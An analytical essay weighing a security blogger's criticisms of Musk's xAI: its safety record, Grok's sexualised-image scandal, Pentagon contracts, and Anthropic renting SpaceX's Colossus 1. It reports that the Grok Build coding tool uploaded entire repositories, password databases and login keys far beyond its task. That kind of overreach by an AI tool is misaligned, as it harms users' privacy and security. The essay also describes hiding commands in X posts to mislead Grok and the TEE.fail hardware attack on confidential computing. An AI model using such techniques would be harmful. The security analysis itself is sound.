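xAI also sounds much less worried than its founder. It calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative", and describes a superintelligent system escaping its developers as something that "hypothetically might" happen. Musk had told a court that AI could kill everyone only two months before.

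A small edit suggests the same thing. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) wrote that better hacking ability in a model "heightens the risk of a rogue AI". In June it rewrote the sentence to warn instead about people using the model for a cyberattack. One sentence doesn't prove much, and misuse is a real danger, but the edit removed the part that matched Musk's warnings.

The best outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. xAI got an F, scoring 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. It had scored 1.17, a D, in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and has since fallen from fourth place to seventh. The new report finds "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Jimmy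 Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety, was among those who had left by February, according to Fortune (2026).

The grade may be somewhat harsh. It predates the June framework, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey this time, so the graders knew less about the company. The institute admits it's hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It has no obvious reason to be hostile to Musk, though, since it published the 2023 letter he signed.

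### The sexualised images

None of the four dangers in xAI's framework covers the harm that got the company into the most trouble with governments in 2026. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok. People used it to edit pictures of women, without their consent, to show them in bikinis or lingerie, and some did the same to pictures of children. Deepfake Watch cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts in ten minutes to undress women. At one point in early January, Grok was producing over 7,700 sexualised images an hour, according to a researcher's data in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, a WIRED story reposted by Reader Supported News.

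xAI's replies were inconsistent. It acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was urgently fixing them, as The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reported. But when WIRED asked about the abuse of Muslim women, xAI sent back an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, referred to output with childlike images and said: "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Fortune (2026) quotes the remark, which plays on the name of Grok's setting for sexual content.

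X then announced meaningful restrictions. Grok's account on X would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that the block on generating new pictures of real people in bikinis applied only where such images are illegal.

The restrictions seem to have partly worked. WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But researchers told WIRED that the new filters had apparently reduced the undressing of real people, and users on Reddit were complaining about the tighter moderation.

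The improvement raises the question of why xAI didn't add such filters before it launched the button. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, says it warned xAI in August 2025 that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited". Deepfake Watch writes that Musk ignored this warning, though nothing public shows that it reached him.

This episode supports Ottenheimer's third step better than the July 2025 posts he relied on. xAI could blame the July posts on an accident, but the button in January was a new feature that did what users asked of it.

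### What follows from a poor record

Musk's record is bad enough to show that his warnings about AI are a poor guide to what his company will do, though whether he believes them is a separate question.

In 2014 Musk had no AI company to promote. Fortune notes that he has also campaigned for stricter regulation, which would presumably bind xAI too. Someone who fears AI can still decide to build it, reasoning that somebody will and that it had better be someone careful. Babuschkin gives roughly this reason for why xAI exists. He says he and Musk asked how to make sure the technology was used for good, then recruited engineers to build it.

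That theory explains why Musk would start an AI company, but not why the company would have no visible safety team three years later, because being more careful than the others was the whole justification. Musk may be insincere, or he may be sincerely worried and build AI anyway without taking much care, which would fit his remark about wanting to be alive to see it. A government doesn't need to know which is true to decide whether to rely on his assurances. Ottenheimer is right that the assurances deserve little trust, but he hasn't shown that Musk's motive for giving them is to deflect blame.

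Other companies also do badly by his rule. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring words were an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice at OpenAI and Google DeepMind too. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. No company scored above a C+ overall, which was OpenAI's grade, but xAI's F is still well below that.

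Musk's record has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A company that leaks its customers' passwords can still be right that passwords should be long. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives similar warnings and has no AI company to promote, and Musk's agreement doesn't weaken his reasons. Ottenheimer doesn't claim in the Babuschkin post that Musk's record disproves the danger, but a reader who comes to see safety talk as propaganda could easily conclude that it does.

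### Ottenheimer's forecast about xAI

Ottenheimer has a record too. In mid-2025, in flyingpenguin's *xAI is Running Out of Money*, he cited a report that on 31 March xAI had only $4 billion left of the $14 billion it had raised since 2023. He argued that Musk was trying to use his platform to rewrite history and would fail, as earlier propagandists had, and that "there's no money in it".

Ottenheimer had good reason to worry about xAI's finances given these figures, though Musk denied the report, and the passage Ottenheimer quotes includes that denial. But xAI did not run out of money, and in January 2026, the month of the image scandal, it raised $20 billion, more than in its first two years. The next month it became part of SpaceX, which has since gone public.

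He did better on whether Grok itself would make money. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) described xAI as "cash-burning" when SpaceX bought it. In May, Advisor Perspectives reported that, because of weak demand, Grok was using only 11% of the computing power at Colossus 1, the data centre Musk then leased to Anthropic. The lease could bring in an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion a year. These figures suggest that renting out the machines is a better business than running Grok on them.

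Even that doesn't clearly support his theory. In a post Willison quoted, Musk said xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, so the 11% may partly reflect the move. And people may have ignored Grok because they preferred ChatGPT or Claude, not because propaganda doesn't sell.

Ottenheimer also allowed for a "delayed crash" that would do more harm a year or two later, and he named 2028 as the year Musk would learn his lesson. That year hasn't arrived, but he never said what would count as a crash, and a forecast that allows for an indefinite delay is very hard to disprove.

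## Can governments and other AI companies trust systems that Musk controls?

In his work, Ottenheimer asks who can read, change or switch off a computer system. He has asked this about the US military's adoption of Grok and about Anthropic's decision to run its Claude models on Musk's machines.

### Grok at the Pentagon

xAI has made two deals with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Ottenheimer runs them together. On 14 July 2025, six days after the MechaHitler posts, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million. The department made awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Then, on 22 December, it signed a separate agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives its three million staff access to commercial AI models.

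In his flyingpenguin post, Ottenheimer attacks the press release about the December agreement, so the post dates from that week or soon after. He writes that Grok was calling itself MechaHitler "just before" the Pentagon signed. That is true of the July contract, but the December agreement came five months later. He also calls the deal "huge", though the release doesn't include a price.

In its release *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the Department of War said it planned to deploy Grok in early 2026 at Impact Level 5, a security standard for sensitive but unclassified information. It also promised staff "real‑time global insights" from X.

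The feed from X alarms Ottenheimer most, although he doesn't explain what harm it would do. His essays with Schneier suggest an answer. Impact Level 5 is meant to prevent leaks of the department's information and does nothing to ensure that incoming information is true. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, could write posts on X to mislead Grok or hide commands in them. xAI had already blamed the July posts partly on Grok echoing what it had just read on X.

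Grok's rivals have a version of this problem too. The Department of War advertises that Gemini, Google's model on the same platform, checks its answers against Google Search, and people can plant false web pages as well as false posts. Grok differs in that Musk owns both the chatbot and the network it would be reading, so he could bias either. But the Department may never have included the X feed. Grok launched on GenAI.mil only around 1 September 2026, months late, and the Department's announcement didn't mention X. If the Department dropped the feed, this objection no longer applies.

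Ottenheimer also objects that xAI had too little of a track record to win such work. He takes his evidence from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, but she wrote it in September 2025 about the July contract. In the letter, published in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official says xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. The awards to three rivals show that the department didn't invent the programme for Musk's benefit, but they don't explain how xAI got onto the list so late.

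Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was working for the government. Ottenheimer skips the question and calls the award "obvious corruption". He gets simpler things wrong as well:

- He says xAI was eighteen months old. It was two years and nine months old.
- He says xAI wrote the department's press release, and offers its style as evidence, including a line about "America's AI revolution". The department used the same phrase when it announced Gemini.
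- The clumsiest passage he mocks, about xAI's "longstanding support" for the government, isn't in the department's release. Fox News quotes it separately.

Ottenheimer's most serious charge is that the government "has eliminated its own capacity to audit the vendor". He says that DOGE, the cost-cutting office Musk led in 2025, fired inspectors general who were investigating Musk's companies. It was President Trump who dismissed them, in January 2025, and the Defense Department's inspector general was among them. The dismissals still weakened independent scrutiny, but "eliminated" goes too far, because members of Congress can demand answers and news organizations can sue for records. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with xAI and its rivals. However, neither a senator's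 letter nor a lawsuit can test what Grok does with the data staff give it.

Warren raised a more practical concern that Ottenheimer leaves out. She saw no sign that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use data about national security or his competitors, and she warned that this could make it hard for the government to switch suppliers. The department can answer the concern about switching, since it released ChatGPT to the military alongside Grok (Fortune, 2026) and staff who distrust one model can use another. But having several suppliers doesn't restrict what each does with the data.

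### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Ottenheimer sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon in flyingpenguin's *Pentagon Goes to War Against America, Anthropic First*. Anthropic had until 5:01 that afternoon to drop its contract's restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to hand over its technology. Like Anthropic's chief executive, Ottenheimer pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

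Ottenheimer also found it odd that Pentagon officials said they would never use AI for mass surveillance, which was already illegal, but wouldn't promise this in the contract. He reasoned that nobody fights this hard to remove a restriction that makes no difference. That is a good argument for suspicion, but officials could also object on principle to a supplier setting conditions on lawful military work, even conditions they expected to meet.

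Ottenheimer predicted that Hegseth would replace Claude with "a weaker model that generates Nazi content", meaning Grok. He added that OpenAI, Google and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, but an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026) the same day described OpenAI and Google as still negotiating. ChatGPT and Gemini have since arrived on GenAI.mil, so Grok has not become the military's only alternative to Claude.

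Ottenheimer was right that the threat to blacklist Anthropic was serious. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By September the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Claude, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

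Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's supply chain risk designation. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out.

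The majority's reasoning in Washington is very close to Ottenheimer's. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing military work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Whoever makes a model can change it, so the customer has to rely on the maker's intentions. If that is a good reason to exclude Anthropic, it also seems to be a reason to exclude xAI, whose owner publicly vowed to change Grok after it gave an accurate answer he disliked.

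In February Ottenheimer called Anthropic "a company that is good" and didn't consider what the Pentagon would be relying on if it kept Claude. By May he was criticizing Anthropic as well.

### Claude on Musk's machines

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis (Willison 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site's mixture of Nvidia H100, H200 and newer B200 chips has the computing power of about 276,000 H100s. SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok. Bloomberg reported that slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link the site to the company's other data centres (summarised in Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

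Ottenheimer replied with flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk*, which tells Anthropic's customers to start a 60-day plan to leave. Its argument, though mixed with insults, is what security professionals call a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, what they could reach, and how.

Encryption protects a message to Claude on its way to the data centre, but software there has to decrypt it so that the model can process the words. A chip turns the words into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, which are numbers that Anthropic adjusted during training. The intermediate results are called activations. The prompt, weights and activations must all be readable by the chip while it is working.

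The encryption that Ottenheimer's team built at MongoDB can't solve this problem, because Claude needs the unencrypted text of a question to answer it. Cryptographers have ways to compute on encrypted data, but these methods are far too slow for a model this size.

SpaceX's staff presumably have physical access to the machines, and they control the building's power. If they also run the host software, which starts programs and assigns them memory, they could in principle copy people's prompts and Claude's replies. They could also copy the weights, which would give them a working Claude of their own. Ottenheimer is right to call that catastrophic for Anthropic. They might alter the weights so that Claude answered differently, which is the kind of integrity failure he worries about most. They could also learn from the traffic how busy a competitor's product is, without reading any messages.

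The difficulty of doing any of this depends on who runs the host software, which the companies have not made clear. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. If Anthropic rents bare machines and installs everything itself, a SpaceX employee would have no login and would have to tamper with the hardware or its firmware, the low-level software built into it, to get in. If SpaceX manages the machines, Anthropic is much more exposed.

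### What confidential computing can prevent

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, for customers who don't trust the machine's owner. A compatible main processor runs the customer's software in an area of encrypted memory that the host software can't read. Data travels encrypted between that processor and the Nvidia chip, and the chip blocks outside attempts to read its working memory.

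The customer can also check the machine before sending it anything secret, through a process called attestation. The chip produces a signed report of its hardware and firmware, and the customer verifies the signature against Nvidia's certificates. If something looks wrong, Anthropic can withhold the key that unlocks the weights.

Ottenheimer mentions this mode but says the operator still controls "the trust chain itself", which is an overstatement. The chain leads back to Nvidia, which certifies a secret key inside each chip, and owning the building doesn't let SpaceX forge Nvidia's signature. Used properly, the mode should protect against an administrator who controls only the host software.

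His argument about physical access is stronger. An H100 doesn't encrypt its working memory, so the protection assumes that nobody can get inside the package and read it. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a cheap device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and showed that an attacker could use them to undermine Nvidia's protected mode as well. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre has. Confidential computing also can't hide how much traffic there is, or stop the owner from switching the machines off.

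These protections help only if Anthropic uses them. Ottenheimer says that neither company's announcement mentioned data isolation or encryption keys controlled by the customer. Companies seldom put such details in a launch announcement, so the omission is weak evidence that the protections are missing. Anthropic also has more to lose from the theft of its model weights than any of its customers do, which is a reason to expect precautions. Still, it was moving customers' conversations onto machines owned by Musk, who had been publicly insulting the company three months earlier. Anthropic could answer much of Ottenheimer's post by publishing how it protects those conversations.

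### Could Musk switch Claude off?

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take back the computing power if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". Ottenheimer calls this a "kill clause" and says Anthropic accepted it "contractually". But a post on X isn't a contract, and Fortune (2026) questioned whether the agreement includes this right. Fortune said that if it does, and a court would enforce it, Musk has powerful leverage over one of the leading AI companies.

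SpaceX can also end the deal by giving notice, without proving that Claude harmed anybody, but Anthropic would get three months to move. On 28 May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could end afterwards with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since amended it. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October, either side can first give notice in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for another, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

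Anthropic also has other computing suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and plans to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), citing Reuters. Losing Colossus 1 would hurt Anthropic and might mean tighter usage limits for Claude customers, but it wouldn't shut Claude down. When Ottenheimer claims that Anthropic's training decisions and refusals "now depend on" Musk's idea of harm, he assumes Musk has much more leverage than this.

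### How xAI has handled secrets

xAI has been careless with secrets of its own. In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported two leaks of its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a company's models. An xAI employee had left one in public code for about two months, where it gave access to unreleased models, including some apparently made for work at SpaceX and Tesla. In July a DOGE employee published another, which opened more than fifty of xAI's models. These leaks show poor housekeeping. They are not evidence that anybody at xAI spied on a customer.

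The Grok Build incident in July 2026 is more troubling because the data belonged to users. Grok Build is a coding assistant that runs on a programmer's own computer. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, quoting The Register, reports that a researcher called Cereblab examined the tool's traffic and found it uploading whole code repositories to cloud storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and saw it upload a password manager's database and the keys used to log in to other computers.

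The company admitted that it had kept such data by default during the early beta, except for customers with a no-retention agreement. It turned default retention off on 12 July and published the tool's code, and Musk promised to delete everything already uploaded. The response was quick and fairly thorough, but Axios noted that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion. SpaceXAI had stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers, and researchers told CyberInsider that it could in theory reverse the change at any time. Users could inspect the published code, but they still depended on what the company did on its servers.

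Axios also pointed out that Anthropic had begun keeping data from its newest models for 30 days for safety work, although it had agreed with some business customers to keep none. So a customer who leaves Claude over the Colossus deal can't assume that Anthropic was more careful with data than xAI. But Anthropic announced its change, whereas users learned about Grok Build's uploads from an outsider.

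### Would SpaceX spy on its best customer?

SpaceX could lose a great deal of money if Anthropic stopped trusting it. The original deal was worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, several times early estimates of the lease's revenue. Anthropic has since ordered extra capacity, which raises the bill to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The agreements could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. It could lose both as customers if it were caught stealing from one.

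This is the best reply to Ottenheimer, who treats Musk's politics as if they settled what SpaceX will do, but it answers some of his fears better than others. Switching Claude off or corrupting its answers would cost SpaceX a fortune, and Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing. Secretly watching the traffic would be much harder to detect, and SpaceX could gain from it because it still sells a competing model. SpaceX has a financial reason to avoid getting caught, but only technical protections and outside inspection can give Anthropic's customers reason to think it is doing nothing wrong.

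Any cloud company poses some version of this risk. Google, for example, also competes with Anthropic and rents it machines. Ottenheimer singles out SpaceX because he trusts its owner least, and xAI's record with user data gives people who don't share his politics some reason to agree. His 60-day deadline is harder to justify. He says Anthropic wanted the capacity for Claude Pro and Max, its paid plans for individuals, so a business with sensitive data could first ask where Anthropic processes its prompts and whether Anthropic will put the answer in a contract.
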